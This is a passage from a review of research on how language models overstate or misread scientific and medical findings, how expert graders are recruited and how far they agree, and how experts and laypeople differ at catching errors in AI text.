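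Peters and Chin-Yee also reported that newer models tended to do worse. When simply asked to summarise the medical abstracts, however, only two newer models, ChatGPT-4o (45%) and LLaMA 3.3 (69%), did worse than the two worst older models, GPT-4 Turbo (30%) and LLaMA 2 (31%). ChatGPT-4.5, DeepSeek and both newer Claude models did better than both of those older models.

Prompting the models not to introduce any inaccuracies raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's net increase went from 26% to 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, and its net increase fell from 11% to 4%.

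For the full articles, the researchers compared the AI summaries with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new studies for clinicians. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

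People often restate the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of human summaries had a generalised conclusion, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21 for AI summaries, or a probability of 55%, which is less than three times the 20% for human summaries.

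Other comparisons with human writers have had mixed results. In *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles*, Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues (2026) had two epidemiologists grade short annotations of 15 papers without telling them who or what had written them. One found no errors in 83% of the human annotations and 64% of those from ChatGPT-3.5, 4 and 5. The other found none in 73% and 36%, respectively. The first grader had produced the ChatGPT-5 annotations, so his grading was not fully blind. One error was ChatGPT-4's statement that a narrative review had used a variety of experimental methods.

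By contrast, two graders in *Using ChatGPT-4 for Lay Summarization in Prostate Cancer Research* scored factual accuracy out of five and gave full marks to 82% and 79% of ChatGPT-4's summaries, compared with 71% and 62% of the original lay summaries. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, ChatGPT-4o also outscored human writers on information and readability, but 11 of the 13 assessors were laypeople. These results do not contradict the finding on scope, because an overall score can stay high when a summary drops one limiting phrase.

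### Whether broad wording is an error

The psychologist Matt Grawitch disputes that most of this is error. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, he argues that an abstract is one of the most constrained parts of a paper, that authors routinely go further in their discussion sections, and that readers expect a summary to include some interpretation. On this view, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far summaries depart from the wording of abstracts, which is a poor guide to whether the summaries distort the evidence.

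The published counts support part of this objection. A generic statement is, by definition, in the present tense. For the four older models, under every prompt, the number of summaries that became general equals the number that changed from past to present tense. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 Turbo changed the tense in 41 of 200 summaries and turned a description into advice in only 5. For these models, the main measure in effect tested tense. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that developers could make models report results in the past tense, but a model that did so would score very well even if it still turned correlations into causes.

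Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad claims are sometimes warranted and that they did not check which ones were. They reply that a person who asks for a summary wants to know what the text claims, and that its authors may have held back a recommendation because their evidence was too weak. Readers may also want less interpretation than Grawitch supposes, since people surveyed for *Generics in science communication* (2026) disfavoured generic wording in scientific reports, while ChatGPT-5 preferred it.

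Checking AI summaries against abstracts can also be too lenient. According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), manual audits have found spin, a presentation that misleads readers about how well a treatment works, in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis. A model that summarised such an abstract faithfully would pass this check but still mislead readers.

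A better test of a coded case is whether the change removes or alters something a specialist would use to decide how far to rely on the finding, such as the length of follow-up or whether the study could show cause. Peters and Chin-Yee published nine randomly selected examples, and about three of them clearly fail this test:

- An abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women who had had gestational diabetes. ChatGPT-4o's summary stated that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk.
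- An abstract concluded that an operation on leg veins was safe and could be performed successfully. DeepSeek's summary called it "safe and effective" and added "significant benefits" for survival without amputation.
- An abstract supported the Mediterranean diet for patients with heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summary recommended it as a "preferred" diet, which implies that it is better than the alternatives.

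The coders classified the diabetes example as a change of tense, but the serious change is from correlation to cause, which their scheme does not cover. Most of the other examples look harmless. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" less cancer in adults with obesity, and the summary changed "was" to "is". The clot example is harder to judge, because only someone who knows when clots form after surgery can tell whether dropping the 90 days matters. Nine examples are far too few to estimate what share of the coded cases are real errors, but they suggest that the headline rates overstate how often the summaries contain them.

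The other part of the reply is that readers act on the broad version. A doctor who reads that a drug is "effective and safe" for young people with diabetes, as LLaMA 3.3 described dulaglutide, might prescribe it more freely than one who reads that two doses beat a placebo over 26 weeks. This is plausible, but Peters and Chin-Yee did not show their summaries to any readers, so their study cannot establish whether users would notice such errors. It also cannot show how often users encounter them, because people ask chatbots many things besides a summary of an abstract from a top journal.

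### Tests on 2026 models

No one seems to have fully repeated the original coding on 2026 models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did not reliably see the pattern. He calls this anecdotal, and it covers only one paper. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) scored 1,800 clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main failing of all three was unsupported claims, a category that could include both broadened and invented findings.

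The closest large test, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured changes in certainty. Models rewrote single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and GPT-5.4-mini judged which version sounded more certain. In one case, a radiologist had listed lung disease as a possible explanation for an unusual space behind the breastbone, but the paraphrase by Qwen3, a small model, attributed the space to the disease.

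Results for the larger models depended on the task. When they rewrote scientific findings as news, Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% of the sentences more certain and 20% less certain, and Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% of them more certain and 24% less certain. But GPT-5.4 made only 15% of them more certain and 31% less certain. When paraphrasing radiology reports, all three models strengthened sentences more often than they weakened them.

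Belem and colleagues also ran five smaller models on 500 whole abstracts, the test closest to the 2025 design. The models made 11% to 23% of the matched claims more certain, 3 to 11 times as many as they made less certain. These figures are less reliable because the team had validated its judge against 129 people for single sentences but not for whole documents.

Two of the practical lessons from 2025 did not carry over. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting a model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased distortion. Instructions to preserve meaning, avoid unsupported content and keep the original certainty lowered the share of distorted news rewrites from 64% to 42%, with no sign of the earlier backfire. The remaining errors were more evenly split between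 the two directions.

Overstatement remains common when newer models combine several papers. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines "smoothing", in which a report draws a stronger or broader conclusion than its sources as a whole justify. An audit that looks for one supporting passage can miss this, because each cited paper may support the claim even though other findings in those papers limit it. The researchers' pipeline uses one agent to collect support for each main claim and another to look for qualifications and counter-evidence. A judging model then scores the claim from 1 to 5, and the researchers treat 3 or more as materially misleading.

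On one set of research questions, 27% of the main claims by OpenAI's Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Claude had been the safest choice in 2025 but did clearly worse than OpenAI's models on this measure.

The agents worked mostly from search results. OpenAI's Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. The researchers then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited, with and without instructions to match each claim to the strength of its evidence.

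| Condition | Luna 5.6: claims scoring 3 or more | Sonnet 5: claims scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Sonnet 5 overstated about half of its main claims by this measure even when given the full documents and no special instructions, so a failure to open the sources explains only part of the problem. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator who scored 73 claims agreed with 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

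Why models strengthen claims remains unclear. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Peters suggests that the people who help fine-tune models may prefer answers that sound helpful and widely applicable. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen claims they already agree with and found no meaningful correlation.

### Subtle and crude errors in a cancer guideline

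Judging whether a medical claim goes beyond the evidence, rather than beyond the wording of an abstract, requires a clinician. Clinicians made that judgement in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, although the models in that study searched for their own sources. In August 2025, the researchers gave GPT o4-mini-high and Gemini 2.5 Pro the 2021 version of the German lymphoma guideline to update. The official revision came out that October, so the models could not have copied it.

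The reviewers sorted the errors in the drafts into six categories: overstated evidence, oversimplification, wrong regulatory status, citation errors, wrong data and invented studies. Of the 62 errors in GPT's draft, 27 were invented studies or wrong study data, which could include a real result credited to a different real trial. A careful reader could find these crude errors by looking up the trials. Without them, GPT's draft would have 35 errors, about the same as Gemini's total of 36.

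The subtler errors were overstatements of modest effects and early-phase results. The models predicted that a combination containing the drug brentuximab vedotin would replace the established chemotherapy, but the committee kept both as options in the official revision. The models also presented belinostat and pralatrexate, which are approved in the United States, as the current standard of care in a guideline for German-speaking countries. A reader could confirm that the drugs and trials exist and still miss these errors.

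A raw error total doesn't show this difference, because it gives equal weight to an invented trial, an overstated benefit and a citation with the first and last authors swapped, a mistake GPT made repeatedly. The study's text doesn't report the number of overstatements separately, so the share of subtle errors is unknown.

Most of the crude errors seem to have arisen when the models combined sources. GPT scored 99.2% for accuracy when the researchers asked it for the details of a single named trial. In the guideline draft, only 16 of the 26 trial results were correct, with 11 of 13 correct in the first half and 5 of 13 in the second. Hirsch and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the research system AI-Q.

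These results come from one guideline and two models that have since been replaced. The main reviewers knew which model had written each draft. A third clinician, who did not know, rescored how well the models had predicted the official changes, and agreement was substantial. A second, blinded score matters even more when judging overstatement, because two oncologists can reasonably disagree about whether a modest benefit should change practice. In the study by Colder Carras and colleagues, the two epidemiologists had the easier task of checking whether each claim appeared in the paper, and one was still consistently stricter than the other.

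## How studies recruit and use expert graders

A study can count subtle misreadings only if its graders can notice them, but many evaluations of AI text don't use domain experts. Van der Lee and colleagues found in 2019 that only 28% of the human evaluations they surveyed had used them (cited in Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026, *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*).

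Researchers who want expert graders usually ask authors to grade answers about their own papers, recruit specialists in the exact subfield, use an institution's staff, or screen crowd workers for credentials. Each method has its own weaknesses.

| Method | Cost | Fit to the question | Independence | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors on their own papers | A few hours each, but only willing authors can do it | Closest | Low, because authors judge accounts of their own work | Wanting the emphasis they would have chosen, or accepting an overstatement that flatters the paper |
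| Specialists in the subfield | Highest, because few people qualify and each answer takes long to grade | Close | Moderate, because specialists often know one another or co-write the study | Sharing the field's assumptions |
| An institution's own staff | Mostly staff time | Close for the institution's own material, uneven beyond it | Low if the institution has a stake in the result | Looking hardest for errors that hurt the institution |
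| Crowdworkers with stated credentials | Lowest | Unknown unless researchers test it | High | Overstated credentials and hurried work |

### Authors on their own papers

Authors know what their own papers found, which is how Illingworth caught the invented memory finding in a summary of his work. Martin-Boyle and colleagues used this advantage in a study meant to catalogue the errors that working scientists notice when an AI system answers questions about research papers. Their team included three scientists, a developer of language models and a researcher in human-computer interaction.

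Two of the scientists wrote 68 questions about nine of their own papers, which covered noise from air flow and inspecting materials without damaging them. A search program picked out relevant sentences from the papers, and Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model the team could run on its own computers, wrote the answers. The scientists commented on every answer. The team then sorted the problems into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures.

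Some of these errors were hard to see from outside the field. When a scientist asked about "BVI noise", the system expanded the acronym as "boundary value problem", but in this field it means blade-vortex interaction, a type of rotor noise. The answer then discussed the wrong kind of sound source, consistently enough that a reader who didn't know the acronym would have had little reason to doubt it. Other errors could be noticed without expertise. One answer reported differences of less than 2% in one comparison and up to 16% in another, while the paper gave a range of 1% to 14%.

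To test the categories, the team recruited ten more scientists through internal networks at NASA's Langley Research Center. They had 10 to 45 years of research experience and took part unpaid. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them. In a two-hour session, they read the answers for the first time and commented freely, then went through them again with a 34-question checklist based on the categories.

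In their free comments, all ten scientists noted a misinterpretation of their papers, but only one noted fabricated citation details, such as wrong authors, journals or identifiers. Eight found such details with the checklist. (The count of eight comes from the published table; only five of the eight are named in the text.) One scientist noticed a faulty citation without the checklist because the system had got the scientist's own name wrong.

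The scientists noticed misreadings more readily than invented citations, although invented citations are usually considered easier to catch. They knew their papers well, so a wrong account of the content clashed with what they remembered. But few people remember the page numbers and identifiers of their references. The scientists had to look these up to catch the errors, and they rarely did so until the checklist required it. Errors that are easy to check can therefore survive an expert review. A study that relies on experts' free comments will probably undercount fabricated details, which an assistant or a database search could find more cheaply.

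These numbers show how many scientists noted a type of error at least once across 12 answers. They are not detection rates, because someone who caught one misinterpretation and missed five counts the same as someone who caught all six. The checklist also always came second, so some of the extra errors might have turned up in any second reading. But a second reading alone probably doesn't explain the jump for citation details, because for most other types of error, only one or two more scientists noted them with the checklist. For example, eight scientists noted a missed main point in their free comments, and one more did so with the checklist.

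Checklists also leave gaps. In their free comments, the scientists found invented equations, false technical properties and false statements of general science, none of which were on the checklist because they had not come up in the first stage. One answer stated that a diffractive optic works through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, and the scientist corrected this to diffraction. The scientists also found the 34 questions tiring, which limits how much longer the list could be.

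Mixtral is now an old and small model, so its mix of errors is weak evidence about current systems. More seriously, Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not show the same answers to non-experts, so their claim that non-experts would miss the subtle errors is plausible but untested in their study.

The closest the study came to a comparison was between two scientists and the model developer. In the first stage, the three of them produced 49 labels to describe what they saw in the 68 answers. Both sides used 20 of the labels, the developer alone used 14, and the scientists alone used 15. Only the developer had labels for missed figures and wrong equations, while only the scientists had labels for incorrect notation, self-contradiction and several ways of being misleading. One answer described how a microphone array had been tested before deployment. The scientist saw that the answer left out the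 main early test and had the sequence wrong, but the developer recorded only missing information.

This comparison can't measure a detection gap, because the developer labelled the scientists' written feedback, which had already pointed out the errors, instead of searching the answers independently. The labels also partly reflect vocabulary. "Misunderstood main point" appears only on the developer's list, although experts are supposed to be best at finding that kind of error. At least four of the scientists' labels, such as "thorough", were praise.

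### Specialists in the exact subfield

Specialists who did not write the source can judge it more independently, but their time is expensive. For *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) recruited ten doctors from academic headache centres in the United States and Canada. The doctors averaged 21.9 years of medical experience, and each had published at least three review articles.

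Ten specialists each wrote a short summary of the evidence on a different clinical question. Three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and a version of Claude Sonnet, summarised research on the same ten questions from article abstracts. Each specialist then graded all four summaries for five questions other than their own, without being told who or what had written them. This produced 200 assessments of 40 summaries, with five specialists grading each summary. The grading took over 120 hours, or more than half an hour per assessment. The organisers had told the specialists to expect about five hours each, for a total of 50.

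This study is unusually relevant because the specialists scored misinterpretation separately from fabricated content and fabricated citations. They started each summary at 10 points for correctness and took off one for each flaw. The human summaries lost the fewest points for misinterpretation, an average of 0.18, which is equivalent to nine flagged misinterpretations in 50 readings. Specialists therefore saw misreadings in one another's work too. Sonnet's summaries lost no points for fabricated citations and scored 9.12 for correctness overall, against 9.14 for the human summaries.

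With so few summaries, the near tie doesn't prove that Sonnet was as accurate as a specialist. The statistical tests treated each set of 50 scores as independent, although the scores came from only ten summaries graded five times each. The summaries also date from early 2025.

Some of the most useful criticism fell outside the scoring rules and concerned the adequacy of the summaries rather than misreadings. One specialist commented that the AI summaries quoted sources accurately but sometimes repeated incorrect information from poor ones. Another objected that the doses given for two migraine drugs were not clinically relevant. Lozano and colleagues explain that such doses can come from trials but never be approved for clinical use. A reader who checked the cited trial might find the dose there and conclude that the summary was sound.

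*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) required even rarer knowledge, of cuprates. These are copper-based superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Physicists have studied them for four decades without agreeing on how they work. Twelve experts wrote 67 questions about the field. The team also assembled 1,726 experimental papers, mostly from the reference lists of 15 review articles the experts recommended.

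Six AI systems answered the questions in December 2024, four by searching the web and two by using the collected papers. Nine of the experts then rated the balance, completeness, brevity and evidence support of each answer as good, OK or bad, without knowing which system had written it. The two systems that used the collected papers did better overall, and Google's NotebookLM scored highest on balance, completeness and evidence.

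The experts noticed that the systems cited early evidence about how electrons pair up in one family of cuprates but did not mention later papers that had revised this view, even when those papers were in the collection. Checking the claim against the early paper would not have exposed the problem. The experts also found that the systems presented speculation as consensus in an authoritative tone. The study gives no rate of misreading because its grade for "support from evidence" combines misreadings with missing and irrelevant citations.

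The study's independence is also limited, because Google staff co-wrote the paper and three of the six systems were Google products or used a Google model. Hiding the systems' names reduces the risk of favouritism but doesn't remove every advantage. For example, the team had instructed NotebookLM to summarise the major differing perspectives, and the experts graded balance, among other things.

Guo and colleagues published the study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, long after newer models had replaced the ones they tested. They acknowledge that this kind of grading doesn't scale to other fields or even to newer models, because few people in the world are qualified to do it.

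### An institution's own staff

An organisation that already employs suitable graders can run a much larger study. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 organisations in 18 countries graded over 3,000 answers to news questions, which the organisations collected in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

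The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers to a shared set of questions, significant sourcing problems in 31%, and significant inaccuracies in 20%. The 45% includes answers that gave no source or too little context, although news outlets often report it as the share of answers that misrepresent the news, as does EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025). Gemini also raised the figure considerably. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with about 34% for the other three assistants together.

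A figure from the BBC's earlier study, published in February 2025, comes closer to measuring misreadings. Almost a fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, according to DW, the German international broadcaster, which took part in the later study.

Staff graders have an advantage when the source is their own organisation's work. Every question in the EBU study asked the assistant to use the participating broadcaster's sources where possible. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical Radio France programme as fact. The Radio France journalist knew the programme was satire, but a reader who had never heard of it might have taken the jokes for reporting. Gemini also slightly altered a quotation from the programme and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information, though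 anyone could have found the faulty link by opening it.

Journalists are trained to check sources and attribution, but this training helps less when an answer depends on a specialist subject. The questions covered tariff calculations, climate change and the bombing of Yemen, and a journalist who handles quotations well may still miss a misreading of a climate study.

The broadcasters also had a stake in the result. They worry that AI answers divert readers from their sites and damage their reputations, and the EBU is pressing regulators to act. To limit bias, the organisers hid the assistants' names and gave the graders written and video briefings with examples. Teams at each broadcaster then checked that every significant issue was well evidenced and correctly classified, which should have removed many false alarms. But the teams did not routinely recheck answers that a journalist had passed,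 apart from checking how sourcing issues had been recorded, so the process did less to catch errors the journalists had missed.

### Credentials on a crowd platform

Researchers who want experts from many fields often turn to a crowd platform. *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recruited participants through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants. Experts needed formal education and at least three years of work experience in the field. Participants wrote questions from their own professional lives, and 484 of them in 32 fields judged AI answers to those questions. The dataset has 2,177 questions.

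The participants marked whether each sentence was correct, whether the attached evidence supported it and whether the source was reliable. Support was incomplete for about 35% of claims in medicine and 31% in law. The systems tested, which included GPT-4 and Bing Chat, are long outdated.

People who judge answers to their own questions understand what they asked, but they may not know the answer. Malaviya and colleagues asked participants for questions that they were curious about and that no single web page could fully answer. The participants marked just over half of the claims as definitely correct, and the researchers suggest that it may be hard to be more confident in a short time. An engineer with three years of experience may also know little about the particular study that an answer cites.

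The researchers checked the participants' labels on answers to 60 questions in engineering and 60 in medicine, their own fields of expertise. They agreed with the participants more than 85% of the time on most kinds of judgement. But they were reviewing existing labels, which tends to produce more agreement than judging from scratch. They did not check the labels in the other 30 fields.

*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, November 2026) shows why a stated credential is weak evidence of expertise. Hartmann asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments referred to a group, an unspecified person or one specific person. Of the participants recruited through Prolific, 41 had listed skills in "English language" and 25 had not. Those who had listed these skills were right 68.5% of the time, and the others 69.0%.

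Hartmann selected seven local students for their strong results in linguistics classes. They scored 80.8%, although English was their second language. With so few students, their lead was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), and two had some prior exposure to the topic from a course on gender and sexuality in English.

The 0.5-point difference could mean that linguistic experts have no advantage on this task, or that the "expert" group contained few experts, and a reader can't tell which from the scores. Hartmann thinks Prolific's category was too vague to identify linguists, and some people may have understood it as simply being good at English. Although the task involved no citations, the same weakness affects any study that accepts a ticked box on a profile as proof of expertise.

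A short test with known answers is a better screen, but researchers should keep its questions separate from the ones they report. Hartmann removed people who did badly on items that required looking up the context, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. This group averaged 78.5% accuracy, but part of the improvement comes from how the group was chosen, because Hartmann used the same accuracy results to select people and to score them.

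### How far physicians agree

Genuine experts also disagree. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026) reports how consistently physicians applied written criteria. Three physicians who had not helped to write the criteria made 1,296 judgements on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers to 159 questions covering 53 diseases and conditions. The researchers compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreement between those two. The average kappa was 0.81, indicating high agreement.

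Agreement was much lower on the criteria about applying evidence, where the three physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on few positive cases. Still, judging whether an answer applies evidence properly is more like judging a misreading than most medical grading is. Agreement can therefore be weak on the judgements that matter most here even when the overall kappa is high.

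*ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, compared two separate groups of physicians on 82,500 matched decisions and found substantial but uneven agreement. Difficult cases were often broadly plausible answers that left something important implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which patients should avoid a drug. One physician might assume the reader would fill the gap, while another might mark the omission as a failure.

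Physicians grading against written criteria probably agree more often than they would in an open search for misreadings. Each answers the same narrow question, such as whether an answer mentions a certain warning, and doesn't have to find the problem first. The doctors who validated SourceCheckup had a similarly narrow task and still disagreed with one another fairly often.

### Design choices to check

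Even studies with well-qualified graders differ in how the graders were connected to the questions, how many people graded each answer and what happened when they disagreed. Readers therefore can't learn much about how a study graded its answers from the word "expert" in its abstract.

| Study | Graders' link to the questions | Graders per answer | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues, ten NASA scientists | Wrote them about their own papers | One | None to settle |
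| Lozano and colleagues | Same specialty, but did not grade the question they had answered | Five | Averaged |
| Guo and colleagues | Belonged to the panel that wrote them | Varied | Averaged |
| EBU | Worked for the broadcaster whose sources the assistant was asked to use | Apparently one | Local teams rechecked significant issues |
| Malaviya and colleagues | Wrote them | One | Researchers reviewed a sample |
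| *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* | Had not written the grading criteria | Three | Majority vote or a fourth physician |

Matching graders to the subfield matters more than their rank or years of experience. A cardiologist may be no better than a careful lay reader at noticing a misread headache trial. A useful report includes how the researchers established graders' competence. Lozano and colleagues, for example, required published reviews and posts at headache centres. If the graders also wrote the study or the papers in question, somebody with no stake should check at least a sample of their judgements.

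Blinding is often only partial. Lozano and colleagues asked their graders to guess which summary a human had written, and they were right in 32 of 50 cases, compared with about 12 or 13 expected by chance. Typing errors revealed some of the human summaries, while some AI summaries included the false statement that they were systematic reviews. The specialists preferred the human summary in 26 of 50 cases, perhaps partly because they recognised a colleague's style. More studies should ask graders to guess, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the blinding worked.

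Graders also need to be able to read the sources, and the study should report whether they did. One headache specialist could not fully assess the first three references in a summary because they were unavailable or not in English. Without the source, a grader can judge only whether a claim fits what they already know. They may catch a claim that contradicts the whole field, but they will probably miss a plausible exaggeration of one trial's result.

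Readers should also check what the graders were told to look for. The NASA scientists' results suggest that researchers should collect free comments first, then introduce a checklist, and report the two separately. Nobody can tell which errors graders would have noticed unaided if they see the checklist first, but without one, low counts for citation details may only mean that nobody looked for them.

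The number of graders per answer affects both accuracy and what a study can report. A study with one grader per answer can't measure agreement, and one strict or lenient person can shift its results. HealthBench has 60,896 physician grades for 29,511 responses, as Agnoli and colleagues report. That is about two per response, enough to reveal disagreement but not to settle it by vote. Combining more people's answers can greatly improve accuracy. In Hartmann's study, the students and self-described experts averaged about 70% individually, but their most common answer was right 86.2% of the time. Voting works this well only when people make different mistakes, so it can't correct a misunderstanding that most of them share.

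Voting can also discard a correct judgement. Suppose three doctors grade a summary, and only one knows that a trial's main outcome was a laboratory measure, not survival. That doctor flags the misreading, the other two pass the summary, and the majority vote counts as no error. Averaging similarly reduces a serious error that one person noticed to a small deduction. For subtle misreadings, it is better to have another specialist check every flag against the source, even if only one grader raised it, and to publish the original judgements alongside the final ones.

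## Experiments that give the same material to experts and non-experts

Expert graders can count the errors in an AI answer, but their counts don't show how many of those errors a non-expert would have missed. To measure that, researchers have to show the same answers to experts and non-experts.

### What a full comparison requires

An ideal experiment would use AI answers that cite real papers and contain a known set of misreadings, which the researchers had planted or had confirmed with several specialists. Experts and non-experts would grade the same answers, and half of each group would also have the cited sources open. The researchers would report detection and false-alarm rates for each of the four resulting groups.

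The false-alarm rate matters because experts may just be stricter. Suppose experts flag 60% of errors and 30% of correct statements, while non-experts flag 40% and 10%. Experts detect 20 percentage points more errors, but each group's detection rate is 30 points above its false-alarm rate. By that measure, the experts flag more statements of both kinds but are no better at telling them apart. Non-experts do seem to grade more generously in at least one other area. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) found that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathic communication.

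The same design could help explain the gap. Non-experts may lack the knowledge to recognise an error, may never open the source, or may trust an answer because it is confident and well written. If the main problem is that they don't open the source, the gap should shrink when everyone is shown the relevant passage. For example, if the gap were 40 points without the source and 15 with it, access to the source would account for 25 of the 40 points. If the main problem is persuasive prose, the gap should shrink when researchers rewrite the same errors in hesitant or clumsy language. Any gap that remains after both changes probably comes from differences in knowledge.

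### Crowdworkers and graduates on the same answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came fairly close to the first part of this design. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions with different numbers of factual errors, at a length of about 100 or 50 words, and corrected the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Raters saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or declared a tie. Wu and Aji converted these choices into Elo ratings, a system that chess organisations use to rank players. If answers A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is:

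expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5.

| Factual errors | Crowd, 100 words | Experts, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1091 | 1162 | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor | 1074 | 1137 | 1002 | 964 |
| About three minor | 1032 | 1024 | 952 | 873 |
| About three major | 1025 | 892 | 937 | 832 |

The crowd rated short answers with major errors only 33 points below short correct ones. That gap gives the correct answers an expected score of 55%, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The experts rated the same two types 197 points apart, for an expected score of 76%. The crowd even rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, while the experts rated them far below.

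These experts were 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not specialists in any of the subjects, and the researchers had removed the questions that required specialist knowledge. Many of the major errors were blatant. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Any attentive reader would notice a problem with that answer, so the difference between the groups probably reflects how carefully people read more than their expertise.

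The minor errors, mostly wrong numbers and invented names, are closer to subtle misreadings. One such error lowered the crowd's rating of a long answer by 17 points and the experts' rating by 25. But the experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 pairs of answers, so chance alone could move one of their ratings by about 50 points. The study therefore can't show whether the experts were better than the crowd at noticing a single small error.

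Wu and Aji also asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4's ratings then reflected factual accuracy better, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not improve significantly. The crowdworkers had apparently not noticed the errors, since a separate question about accuracy would have let them report any doubts that an overall preference had hidden.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to record whether news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides by models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B contained specific types of error, such as factual errors. The three researchers annotated 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as a substitute for an expert group. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

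The researchers acknowledge that their own annotations are not strictly unbiased. They also compared overall error rates rather than verdicts on individual answers, and the rates can be similar even when many verdicts are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong and the crowd flags 15, of which only 8 are wrong. The crowd's estimate of the error rate is 5 points too low, but the crowd has missed 12 of the 20 wrong answers and flagged 7 correct ones.

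Crowdworkers in this study did raise false alarms. They were more likely to mark a response as factually incorrect when Hosking and colleagues showed them one that the model had written for a different request, although being off-topic doesn't make a statement false. A poor first impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

Both studies used models that are long outdated. This matters less than it would in an audit, because the studies tested human raters. But newer models probably make fewer blatant errors, and many people have had three more years of practice with chatbots.

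### Accurate and inaccurate medical advice

The more recent *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether laypeople can recognise bad medical advice. The researchers took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers then chose 30 of GPT-3's high-accuracy answers, 30 of its low-accuracy answers and 30 answers by the website's doctors, and showed each participant ten of the 90 without revealing who had written them. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

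The 96 laypeople in the main test judged 95% of the high-accuracy answers and 87% of the low-accuracy ones valid, a difference of only 8 points. They judged 81% of the doctors' answers valid.

The answer key has two weaknesses. First, physicians could rate an answer as accurate, "maybe" accurate or inaccurate, and three ratings of "maybe" with one of accurate were enough to put it in the low-accuracy group, so a participant who accepted such an answer had not necessarily missed a definite error. Second, the physicians knew that AI had written the answers. When three of them later rated the doctors' answers, they scored the AI answers as significantly less accurate than the doctors', but a separate group of physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect distrust of AI.

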